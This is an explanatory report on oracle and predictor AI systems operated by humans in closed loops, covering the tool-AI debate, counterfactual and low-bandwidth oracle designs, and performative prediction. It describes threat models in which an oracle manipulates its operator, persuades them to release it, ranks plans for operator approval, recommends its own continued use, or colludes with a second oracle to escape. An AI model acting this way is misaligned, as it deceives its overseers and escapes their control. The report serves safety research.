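# Human operators who close the loop around oracles and predictors

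## What an oracle is, what an agent is, and what the operator does between them

An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It does not send emails, move money or control machinery. Researchers concerned about the safety of very capable AI have repeatedly returned to the idea because a system that can only answer questions seems to leave all other actions to a human. This person, the operator, questions the system and may act on its answers.

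The operator can also ask the oracle what to do, do it, report what happened and ask again. Over enough rounds, the two may pursue a goal much as an agent would, even though the oracle only answers questions and the operator never works out a plan. How safe the oracle remains in this arrangement depends on what an agent is and how much of the work the operator does.

### Oracles and predictors

The usual definition of an Oracle AI, from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The exception matters because someone reads the answer and may act differently as a result. Engineers can remove every other connection between the machine and the outside world, but they have to leave this one because an oracle that can't answer questions is useless.

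*Oracle AI*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, sorts question-answering systems by what people ask of them. An advisor computes an answer to "what ought we to do?". A question-answerer gathers data to answer a particular question. A predictor takes a body of data and produces a probability distribution over future data. The page acknowledges that a question-answerer may be hard to distinguish from an advisor. The same machine can serve as either, depending on whether the operator asks "Which bridges are open?" or "Which way should I drive?"

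In this report, a predictor is an oracle whose answers are probabilities of events, sometimes conditional on an action. An operator might ask it "How likely is rain tomorrow?" or "How likely is this patient to recover if she takes the drug?" An answer to the second kind of question is much closer to advice. Researchers are actively developing predictors, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a recent design.

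One old objection holds that an oracle must be an agent already, before any operator comes along. LessWrong summarises an informal argument to this effect by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. For any question there are many possible beliefs and few correct ones, so a system that reliably arrives at the correct ones must be selecting for correctness, and selecting for something amounts to having a goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so the oracle might come to seek it. This is a worry about what the oracle itself is after. The trouble with the operator is separate, and it would remain if Yudkowsky were wrong and the oracle had no goals of any kind. (Whether software that only advises is safer than software that acts was also the crux of the dispute over "tool AI" that began in 2012.)

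### Two accounts of agency

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) count as an agent anything that we can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through effectors. A person senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands, legs and mouth, while a robot uses cameras and motors. A complete description of an agent would list the action it takes after every possible history of perceptions. An outside observer judges how well the agent does, using a performance measure that need not appear inside the agent.

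*Intelligent Agents* recognizes that its definition covers nearly everything. It treats a calculator's square-root key as a very simple agent that perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. A later edition, which replaces "effectors" with "actuators", says that one could view a calculator this way but that doing so hardly helps anyone understand calculators. Both editions present the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

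By this standard an oracle is an agent in the sense that a calculator is, and an oracle with an operator is one in a much fuller sense, because the operator's eyes and hands serve as the sensors and effectors. But the standard is too easy to meet, since a rowing crew would also count as an agent. It also leaves open whether the behaviour comes from the oracle or the operator. Russell and Norvig give an example that bears on this question. Suppose a clockmaker knows that a customer will fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and builds in a mechanism that moves the hands on that day. The clock will show the right time in Australia, but they remark that the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer.

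*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), by a group mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposes a stricter test based on adaptation. A system is an agent if it would follow a different policy were its actions to have different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A firm that sets its price to make a profit passes the test, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that exactly fits a pipe stops the water very well, but it is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

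Their smallest worked example is a mouse on ice. The mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and heads left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it was heading, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the change will then head left, and this switch is the evidence that it is an agent.

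The same method separates ends from means. The mouse would also change direction if the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way. But if the experimenters made the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it got the cheese, it would no longer change its policy when the ice changed, which shows that it had been adapting to the ice in order to get the cheese.

All of this assumes that the system receives information about the change. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it exactly as before, so the thermostat fails the test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They reason the same way about most systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished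 policy generally does not.

Once its training is over, an oracle looks at first like the thermostat, because it will give the same sort of answer to the same question whatever its last answer caused. Yudkowsky's argument also seems to me incomplete here, since searching for correct beliefs differs from choosing answers for their effects, and only the second would pass the causal test. (Training that rewards an oracle for the effects of its answers could produce the second.) But if an operator reports that an action no longer works as it did, and the next answer and the next action change because of that report, then the oracle and operator together have adapted in the way the definition requires. Merely reacting to a report would not be enough, because thermostats also react to readings.

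### A follower and an adviser

Kenton and colleagues also analyse a machine learning system that is structured like an operator with a predictor but has no human in it. A critic predicts the reward for each available action, and an actor picks an action. Q(A) is the critic's prediction for the action A that the actor picks, and R is the reward that follows. The actor's score is Q(A), so it does best by picking the action the critic rates highest. The critic's score is −(R − Q(A))², which is greatest when its prediction is accurate.

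So one component is scored only on following advice and the other only on being right. Neither score requires a high reward, but together the two components still steer towards high rewards.

A detailed model of the system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarse model that leaves out the advice contains one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate. They reject a halfway model that treats the critic as an agent and the actor as part of the machinery, because analysing incentives with that model leads to the conclusion that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. I find this the paper's most useful point for thinking about oracles, because someone who examines only the oracle's incentives and treats the operator as a passive link between the answer and the world is using the same halfway model.

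In this method, what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes, so whether something is an agent depends on the chosen level of detail. The algorithm also goes wrong when a human and a robot share one goal, because it assigns every decision to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hold that there are two agents in this case, and they leave fixing the problem to future work. An operator and an oracle that faithfully serves the operator's goal would closely resemble this case.

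### Once round the loop

A driver on the way to a hospital appointment enters the address in a navigation app. The app computes a route and announces the first turn, and the driver turns the wheel. Later, a barrier blocks the road to the bridge. The driver reports the closure and asks for another way, and the app computes a new route from there.

That is one circuit of a closed loop, a cycle of question, answer, action and observed result in which the result becomes part of the next question. If the driver had printed the route at home, there would still have been a question, an answer and an action, but the driver would have had to deal with the barrier alone.

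When the causal test is applied to the driver and the app, the result is split. If the bridge closes, the route changes, and the app makes most of that adjustment once it receives the news. If the hospital moves the appointment to another building, the driver starts the adjustment by changing the destination. The pair adapts in both cases, with the means coming largely from the app and the end largely from the driver.

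The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* specifies an automated taxi. Its actuators include the steering, accelerator, brake, signal and horn, and its sensors include cameras, a speedometer and GPS. In the hospital driver's car, a person does nearly all of the sensing and control, though the app can locate the car without the driver's help. In the automated taxi, the human only requests a destination, using a keyboard or microphone.

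Between those two vehicles lie many ways to share out the work. It helps to break the operator's part into eight roles:

1. Setting the goal: deciding what the questions are for.
2. Framing the question: putting the goal into words, with whatever constraints the operator remembers to include.
3. Choosing among answers: taking one of three routes, or none of them.
4. Checking: comparing an answer with something independent of it, such as a road sign, while there is still time to turn off.
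5. Carrying out: turning the wheel.
6. Observing and reporting back: seeing the barrier and telling the app.
7. Remembering between queries: keeping track of what has been tried, when the system keeps no record.
8. Stopping: ending the questions, or the journey.

An operator can keep some of these roles and lose others. A driver who is given a single route and looks at nothing else still steers, but no longer chooses or checks. Remembering is the easiest role to overlook. If an oracle retains nothing between questions, any plan that runs over several days exists only because the operator remembers it.

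*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in decreasing order of involvement. Its "operator" is a user who is always in charge, does most of the planning and calls on the system for help, which is narrower than the sense used here. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs approval, and the paper lists how to keep such approvals from becoming meaningless as an open question. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. These levels suit software that acts for itself. None of them obviously fits someone who does all the physical work and makes none of the decisions, a position an oracle's operator can end up in.

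### Whose agency

For any operator and oracle in a closed loop, we can ask whether the pair is an agent and, if it is, whose agency it is. A yes to the first question does not settle the second. The hospital driver and the app adapt together, but hardly anyone would say that the app was going to the hospital. If the driver instead asked the app where to go and what to do on arrival, it would be much less clear whose agency it was, although the same person would still be driving. Only particular cases can show which roles matter most for the second question.

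The cases differ a great deal, partly because many AI products in use in 2026 act through their own tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 such products as they stood on 31 December 2025. To be included, a product needed write access to a computer and the ability to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions. The user's role varies widely among these products. Some chat assistants carry out one set of actions and wait for the next prompt. Some command-line tools ask for confirmation before they edit a file or run a command. Two of the five browser agents give the user little or no chance to intervene between the request and the result. On some business platforms, a person sets the triggers in advance, and an incoming email later starts the work with nobody present.

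Operators' ability to stop these products also varies. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, but four that run autonomously had no documented stop option. The division of labour can also change within a single product. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for carrying out tasks on the web, can answer questions or act autonomously on websites, and users may not anticipate which requests will trigger autonomous action.

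## The tool AI proposal of 2012 and the human who carries out the answers

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why he would not recommend donating to the institute. The institute hoped to build a very powerful AI whose goals matched human ones. Karnofsky (2012) thought it had overlooked a safer option, which was software that works out what to do and leaves people to do it. The debate that followed was largely about what is gained by having a human carry out the plan.

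### Display or execute

Karnofsky described two kinds of program that both start by calculating, from a fixed body of data D, which action A would maximise some quantity P. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, stating what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P. An agent instead executes A.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He argued that such software has no reason to trick anyone, because it is instructed only to calculate and display, not to make P large. It could still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same to be true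 of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.

He reserved the word "oracle" for a system with its own drive, which people either lock in a box or design to want to be helpful. *Thinking inside the box* defines the term more broadly, and his tool is an oracle under that definition because it only displays answers. Users ask the tool planning queries, which are questions about what action or sequence of actions would achieve a stated goal.

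Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need data and that collecting data is already a way of acting. He replied that a tool takes its data as given and, where more would help, displays a recommendation to collect it. He said people could drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that the data collection worked as intended. Other critics predicted that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky thought this justified security measures against such people, but not work on a theory of friendly goals.

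He described the human's role a little later, in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He used AIXI as an example, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer can run exactly. A program would compute the best policy by AIXI's standard, print it in readable form and answer questions about its likely effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would examine the policy and adjust the program, for instance by changing the quantity it maximises, until the policy looked safe and desirable. They would then implement the policy by other means. They would repeat the process until they were confident in the program, "at which point more automation may be called for".

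That is a closed loop built around a policy query, which asks for a rule saying what to do in every situation that may arise. A policy is hard to check because the person checking it has to foresee those situations, whereas someone who asks for one action at a time can judge each action in the circumstances that call for it. In Karnofsky's proposal, people set the goal, check the answer, carry it out and can stop. He also expected them to hand over some of this work as their trust grew.

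### What the display leaves out

Yudkowsky answered on behalf of the institute. He called the proposed system a "planning Oracle" and objected that its simple description left out most of the difficulty. No program can examine every possible action, so the plan it displays depends partly on P and partly on which plans its search method finds easily. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where the result of every move is known exactly, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer.

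Explaining the plan to the user is another problem. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. The user could insist on plans that people can understand, but a program that selects explanations for their effect on the reader can go wrong in new ways. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, reads that death is certain and close, and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

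In the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?*, a commenter objected that this example describes an agent, because a tool would tend to choose the answer and its presentation separately and so would not pick a presentation for its effect on the patient. The objection is fair, and separating the two choices removes one route to manipulation, but it doesn't ensure that the display contains what the user needs to know. In Yudkowsky's example, two plans would get a grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A display routine built without the knowledge that music matters to people may not list that loss, while one that listed every physical effect would produce a list too long for anyone to finish reading.

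Karnofsky was not persuaded. He pointed out that nobody could make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, yet its developers had built a map that shows users what it predicts and roughly why. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest for film recommendations, which blended 107 algorithms. He thought anyone would have a much harder time working out why it recommended a particular film. Mistakes in both examples do little harm, though. A driver learns to trust a route planner by driving many of its routes, and the bad ones waste a few minutes. People can't learn to trust a plan this way if they can carry it out only once and can't reverse it.

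Yudkowsky was less sure about the role of the human in the middle. He wrote that anyone who decided to build a planning oracle should understand, on a technical level, what passing its plans through a human accomplishes. He had thought about how to describe this precisely but admitted that he hadn't got very far. In the same year, *Thinking inside the box* concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

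### Oracles and genies

Nick Bostrom, whom LessWrong credits with the name "Oracle AI", compared oracles with genies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. An oracle is easier to confine and has less need to understand what its user really wants, because it doesn't act on the request directly as a genie does. But a genie could show its user the likely results before acting, or work in stages and let the user review each one. Bostrom thought that either system could make its operator extremely powerful, and that neither offers much protection if the operator uses it foolishly.

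The preview is important because Karnofsky's tool combines a pause in which a person can say no with reliance on a person to do the work, and a system can have either without the other. A genie that waits for approval provides the pause but does the work itself. If the user of an oracle does whatever appears on the screen, a person still does the work, but there is no real pause.

### The equivalence argument

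Put as simply as possible, the case against Karnofsky's distinction runs as follows:

1. The tool and the agent perform the same computation, with the same P and the same D.
2. They therefore arrive at the same plan.
3. An obedient human carries out the tool's plan, as motors would carry out the agent's.
4. The tool and its operator therefore have the same effect on the world as the agent.

Stuart Armstrong, lead author of *Thinking inside the box*, examined Karnofsky's proposal in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He concluded that a tool seemed slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". His examples are useful for testing each step.

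Armstrong imagines a plan that consists of killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the human race. An agent could start carrying it out itself, but people following the plan would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop, even if the wording had disguised its purpose. A tool that allows for this will rate the plan as ineffective and favour plans that people never want to stop, or can't stop until it is too late.

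Whether a tool allows for this depends on how it scores plans, a point that commenters under Armstrong's post also raised. Karnofsky's wording suggests a tool that scores each plan as if somebody will carry it out in full. Suppose a monstrous plan X would yield a P of 100, a decent plan Y would yield 60, and an abandoned plan would yield nothing. This tool ranks X first, and the operator reads it and refuses. A second tool might instead score what will happen once it has displayed a plan. If the operator would complete X with probability 0.05 and Y with probability 0.9, the scores are 5 and 54, so Y ranks first. But if a soothing summary would raise the probability of completing X to 0.8, X with that summary scores 80 and ranks above Y.

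With the first scoring rule, the operator's judgement is an independent check on the plan. The second rule removes that independence because the tool's computation already includes a prediction of the operator's judgement, so the operator sees only plans they are likely to approve. The human therefore does change the computation, but doesn't always improve it.

Another of Armstrong's observations applies under both rules. Most plans would go better with a superintelligent adviser available, so plans that have people return for more advice will tend to score well. Further use of the AI is then an instrumental subgoal, something sought because it helps with many different final goals, and a tool could recommend its own continued use even if it had no desire to stay in use.

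An agent executes the plan at the top of its list, but a tool can show the list to its operator. Asked to prevent human suffering, a tool might list killing everyone and curing all diseases, and the operator would choose the second. Armstrong doubted that real lists would be so convenient. The first several hundred entries might be different ways of killing everyone, and the good plans might not appear at all. The operator could still see from such a list that the question had gone badly wrong, then correct the system and try again. An agent would have executed the first plan without giving that warning.

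The benefit depends on the operator understanding the entries. A real entry would probably be a list of instructions, such as to run an algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician, or just a series of commands to type, rather than "kill all humans". The operator would then be choosing between summaries, and Armstrong thought that writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem. People can't train the system by picking the better of two summaries when they don't know what either one summarises. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which he considered better than nothing but a weak safeguard.

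A person who carries out the answers in place of a motor and stops after Beatrice's death is acting on a value that nobody wrote into P. People bring thousands of such values to any task without listing them, while motors have none. People also work slowly, so early results can come in and colleagues have time to object. But people have weaknesses that motors lack. According to LessWrong's summary, *Thinking inside the box* warns that an oracle could exploit human psychological vulnerabilities through social engineering, manipulating people into doing things they otherwise wouldn't.

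These contributions don't all fail under the same conditions:

| What the human can add | If the operator always complies | If the operator can't judge the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Lost | Still possible, but the operator will refuse good plans as readily as bad ones |
| Delay | Remains, and gives other people time to step in | Remains, but helps only if trouble shows while there is time to stop |
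| Comparison of several plans | Lost, because the operator takes whatever the tool ranks first | Only as good as the tool's summaries |
| Values never stated in the question | Have no effect on the current plan, though the operator can word the next question differently | Come into play only when the operator sees the results |

An operator who always complies is rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without a check that could have changed the outcome. An operator who tries hard to check a plan but can't judge it may end up doing much the same. Karnofsky's procedure excludes automatic compliance, since people keep revising the program until they like the policy. But it doesn't address operators who can't judge the policy and may like it because the printout omits its flaws.

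**Same effect on the world.** Even a perfectly obedient person is slower and weaker than a machine and makes more mistakes. No operator could carry out a plan that calls for a thousand precise actions in the next second. This limit applies in both columns of the table, but it restricts good plans as much as bad ones, and it gives people a reason to replace the operator with something faster. Apart from this limit, the argument holds for an obedient operator who is shown one plan at a time.

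### Would people stop at oracles?

Yudkowsky noted in 2012 that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without waiting for the driver to agree, and high-frequency trading programs execute orders within microseconds. Human advice is usually too slow or expensive to get, or adds too little. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen developed this into an economic argument that somebody would build agents even if oracles were safe, because agents can do more than oracles, and do it better and faster.

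Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took the other side in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). He marked his argument as low-confidence and assumed that researchers had found a way to make oracles honest and non-manipulative. He reasoned that any safe design will be less effective than some unsafe one, so at some point people will have to agree not to build the unsafe one. He thought that oracles were a good place to stop, and that if they proved too weak, people could ask them how to build better ones and make the changes by hand.

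He also expected an agreement on oracles to be easier to keep. An outside auditor has at least a chance of verifying that an AGI only puts pixels on a screen, whereas a rule about how much impact an agent may have would be vague and hard to enforce. A rogue employee could also easily alter an agent to stop asking permission, but turning an oracle into an agent might take more technical work.

One commenter replied that humans who are "technically in the loop" may make little difference in practice, and that leaving them out is sometimes an advantage because it saves time. A company that had profited from each upgrade to its AI would also insist that the next one still fell short of general intelligence. Byrnes conceded that his comparison would be pointless if neither kind of agreement could hold.

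In 2022 he added a note at the top of the post saying that it was old, contained some errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". The note doesn't identify the errors, so the post can't be cited as his present view. His point about the barrier has held up worst. He had already doubted that it would be very high, and the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025 show how readily developers connect models to tools that act. Often they need only a scaffold, ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. His point about auditing holds up better, but the rule he had in mind covers only the machine. A system that only lights up pixels satisfies the rule even if the person at the screen does everything the system recommends.

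### An agent with a narrow channel

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by a Google DeepMind group, comes close to endorsing the equivalence argument. The report is mainly about how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, but it also considers whether AGI has to be "agentic". It grants that high intelligence can in theory exist without agency, and gives oracles as the standard example. But it predicts that pressure to reduce human oversight will favour autonomy, and that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents.

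The report qualifies the idea of a non-agentic oracle only in a closing note on subtleties, which it says it has treated very superficially. On this account, an oracle that interacts with a persistent world, such as a language model that answers questions, is an agent whose actions are text, with "reduced controllability and action-bandwidth". Controllability here most naturally means how far the oracle can control the world, and bandwidth means how much it can do in a given time. The world is persistent in the sense that changes caused by one answer remain when the next question arrives.

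On its own, the statement is weaker than it may seem. In the report's framework, an agent issues actions and receives observations and rewards. This description is almost as easy to meet as Russell and Norvig's. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues is stricter, and a trained language model would probably fail it without an operator reporting back.

Genewein and colleagues go on to make a stronger claim. Even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable, and to steer its users towards questions with more predictable answers. That incentive needs an oracle whose goal extends beyond the present answer to later ones, which is a matter of design. (Answers can also change what they predict without any such incentive.)

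The passage mentions users only as people whom an oracle might manipulate, but they largely determine how narrow the channel is. An oracle has very little control if a cautious operator acts on one answer in ten after a week's thought, but the same model has far more if the operator acts on every answer within minutes and types the result straight back in.

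## Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles, and answers that change what they describe

An oracle's influence through its readers matters most when its score depends on what happens after it answers, because an answer can then score well by changing what happens. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company collapses, and the prediction comes true. A more capable oracle might find an answer that persuades its operator to release it, and then get a high score by other means.

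In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke published two oracle designs intended to be safe even if the oracle would manipulate its users whenever doing so would raise its score. The low-bandwidth oracle can convey very little information. The counterfactual oracle can give any answer, but is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

### A short list of permitted answers

Before asking a question, the operator of a low-bandwidth oracle draws up a short list of permitted answers and checks that each would be harmless to read. The oracle picks one, the operator reads it and may act on it, and the oracle is scored once the outcome is known. If the permitted answers are the names of ten shares, the oracle can't use its answer to argue for its release. It could still influence the market, because naming one share as the most likely to collapse could frighten investors.

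Low-bandwidth oracles offer protection because each answer carries little information. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among ten options carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A plan of 1,000 characters, roughly a long paragraph, takes up 8,000 bits at eight bits per character. An operator can get the whole plan out of a yes/no oracle with 8,000 questions, by asking whether the first bit is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on. With ten options per question, about 2,400 questions are enough. At one question every ten seconds, a person would need about 22 hours with the yes/no oracle and just under seven with the ten-option one. A scaffold that asks ten questions a second could finish the yes/no version in about 13 minutes.

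The operator could inspect the list that each answer comes from. But the assembled text is one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, too many for anyone to check in advance. It could contain an argument, a deception or working computer code, which the short list was meant to keep out.

Armstrong and O'Rorke considered a small version of this problem, in which an operator gets a ten-bit answer by asking one oracle for five bits and a second oracle for the other five. There is no difficulty if the operator can verify the first half without the second, because they can then reward the first oracle and shut it down before running the second. If neither half can be verified without the other, each oracle could supply half of a message that leads the reader to release them both. Armstrong and O'Rorke concluded that the best questions for this design break down into small ones whose answers the operator can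 verify independently before going on.

Some long searches meet that condition. An electrician looking for one faulty part among 1,024 could ask whether it lies in the first half of the circuit, confirm the answer with a meter, and repeat the process on the half that contains the fault. The electrician would find the part after ten answers and would have checked each one. But an operator who receives a plan one bit at a time can't check whether the 417th bit should be a 1, because the plan works or fails as a whole. The operator can only score the 8,000 answers together.

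Scoring the answers together also breaks the assumption that each question is a separate episode, with the oracle's score for one answer independent of later ones. The readout is a single episode with a very wide channel. Wiping the oracle's memory after each answer wouldn't restore the separation if the operator includes the earlier bits in the next question. The design also doesn't protect against an operator who wants a dangerous plan and is willing to spend a day collecting it.

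### Answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle has no limit on the length of its answers. In the procedure Everitt and colleagues describe, the operator submits a question, and the oracle's answer stays hidden while a biased coin decides between two modes. In read mode, the operator reads the answer and the oracle's reward is always 0. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. When the correct answer becomes available, for instance next week's share price, a machine compares the oracle's answer with it and gives the oracle a reward of 1 or −1.

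To show why this works, they use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark an agent's decisions and rewards. The diagram for an ordinary question-answering system contains the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. An arrow runs from the answer to the world because people read the answer. The question, the answer and the world each have an arrow to the reward, because together they determine whether the answer counts as correct.

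An agent has an intervention incentive on some part of the diagram if controlling that part would raise the best reward it could expect. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward, once they have removed any information that is useless for the decision. In the ordinary system, an arrow leads from the world to the reward, so the system can gain from influencing the world, and it can do so through the arrow from the answer to the world. Read mode removes the incentive by cutting the arrows into the reward, while reward mode leaves the incentive but cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system has no way to act on it.

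A companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), depicts the same idea with twin worlds. People read the answer in the actual world, but the reward comes from an imagined world in which they don't. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) goes further and removes the answer only in the world that the oracle uses for planning, so the operator never has to give up a real answer.

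The coin-flip version needs questions whose correct answers become known even when nobody has read the oracle's reply. Questions about share prices qualify, but requests for plans generally don't, because a plan that nobody reads isn't carried out and has no result to score. The design therefore suits forecasting oracles much better than advisory ones.

When a counterfactual oracle is used in a closed loop, reward mode removes only the current answer's influence. The operator has already acted on earlier answers, and those actions shaped the world in which the oracle now earns its reward. An oracle that pursues only the reward for the present question has no incentive to exploit this, but one that planned across questions could exploit it. Separate organisations could also undermine each other's precautions. If each runs its own counterfactual oracle with its own coin, one oracle's unread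 answer describes a world in which people may be reading the other's.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Even when the incentive is gone, the operator still reads some answers, and reading them can change the outcome. A prediction is performative if people act on it and thereby change the probability of what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a lender that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

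Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.1. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw, and it fails with probability 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore both self-confirming, meaning that each is still accurate after people have read it.

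Scoring the forecaster on accuracy doesn't settle which forecast to publish. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected penalty for a forecast of 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and it is also 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9, even though the difference matters a great deal to the depositors.

In other cases the score does favour one self-confirming forecast, but it doesn't take the depositors' interests into account. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smoother version of the bank example with self-confirming forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected squared penalty at 0.6 is 0.24, so a forecaster who knew how readers would respond would score better by forecasting 0.1 or 0.9. This is a small example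 of the incentive to make the world more predictable, which Genewein and colleagues described.

A counterfactual oracle avoids that incentive, but its forecast may be wrong for the people who read it. Suppose the bank in the original example would fail with probability 0.3 if no forecast appeared. The oracle reports 0.3, depositors are reassured, and the probability falls to 0.1. If the probability without a forecast were 0.6, publishing that figure would raise it to 0.9. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because the assumption that nobody reads the answer becomes false once someone does. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer then describes a different situation from the one the reader is in.

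*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies, meaning forecasts that lead people to prevent what was predicted. For example, a regulator might read that a bank will fail with probability 0.6 and arrange a loan that saves it. The forecast was useful even though the regulator's response made it inaccurate. An oracle trained to be accurate after publication could avoid giving such a warning, while a counterfactual oracle would not be penalized for it.

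Social scientists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether accurate public predictions of social events were possible. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate prediction is always possible and computationally efficient, however predictions influence the data. He also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, the 0.9 forecast for the bank is accurate and helps to ruin the bank.

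### Many rounds of forecast and response

So far each forecast has appeared once. In a closed loop, the result of one forecast helps to determine the next. Suppose a forecaster covers a large group of similar banks, and depositors respond gradually, so that after a forecast p the probability of failure is

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p.

Each year the forecaster publishes the failure rate observed the year before. The forecasts then run as follows, from two different starting points:

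| Year | Starting from 0 | Starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.1875 | 0.2375 |

Both sequences approach 0.2, the only value for which p = 0.1 + 0.5p. The distance to 0.2 halves every year because the slope is 0.5. The forecaster was only copying last year's rate and the depositors were only looking after their savings, but together they moved the failure rate toward 0.2 without either aiming for it.

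Perdomo and colleagues worked out general conditions under which this kind of process settles down. They consider a model with adjustable parameters, θ, instead of a single forecast. Deploying the model affects people's behaviour and produces a distribution of data, D(θ). The developers then find the parameters that give the smallest average error on that data, deploy the new model, collect new data and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

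Their theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the error function can change as the parameters or the data change.
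- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the error function curves upwards. A large γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, the only parameter is p, and with squared error both β and γ equal 2. The failure rate moves by 0.5 for each unit the forecast moves, so ε is 0.5. The condition becomes 0.5 < 1, and the factor of 0.5 is the halving in the table.

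ε depends on how strongly people respond to the forecasts. If the depositors responded half as strongly, the slope would be 0.25 and the forecasts would settle at about 0.13. If their response were more than one for one, small errors would grow from round to round instead of shrinking.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining never settles. The outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it is lower. Drivers could produce this pattern by staying off a road when an app predicts a jam and crowding onto it when the app predicts a clear run. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Because of the jump at 0.5, no finite ε satisfies the condition. The single bank with two self-confirming forecasts has a jump too, but its forecasts settle after one round, at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where they started. So when the condition fails,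 retraining may never settle, or it may settle at different points depending on where it starts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail once any one of their assumptions is dropped, but it doesn't always fail.

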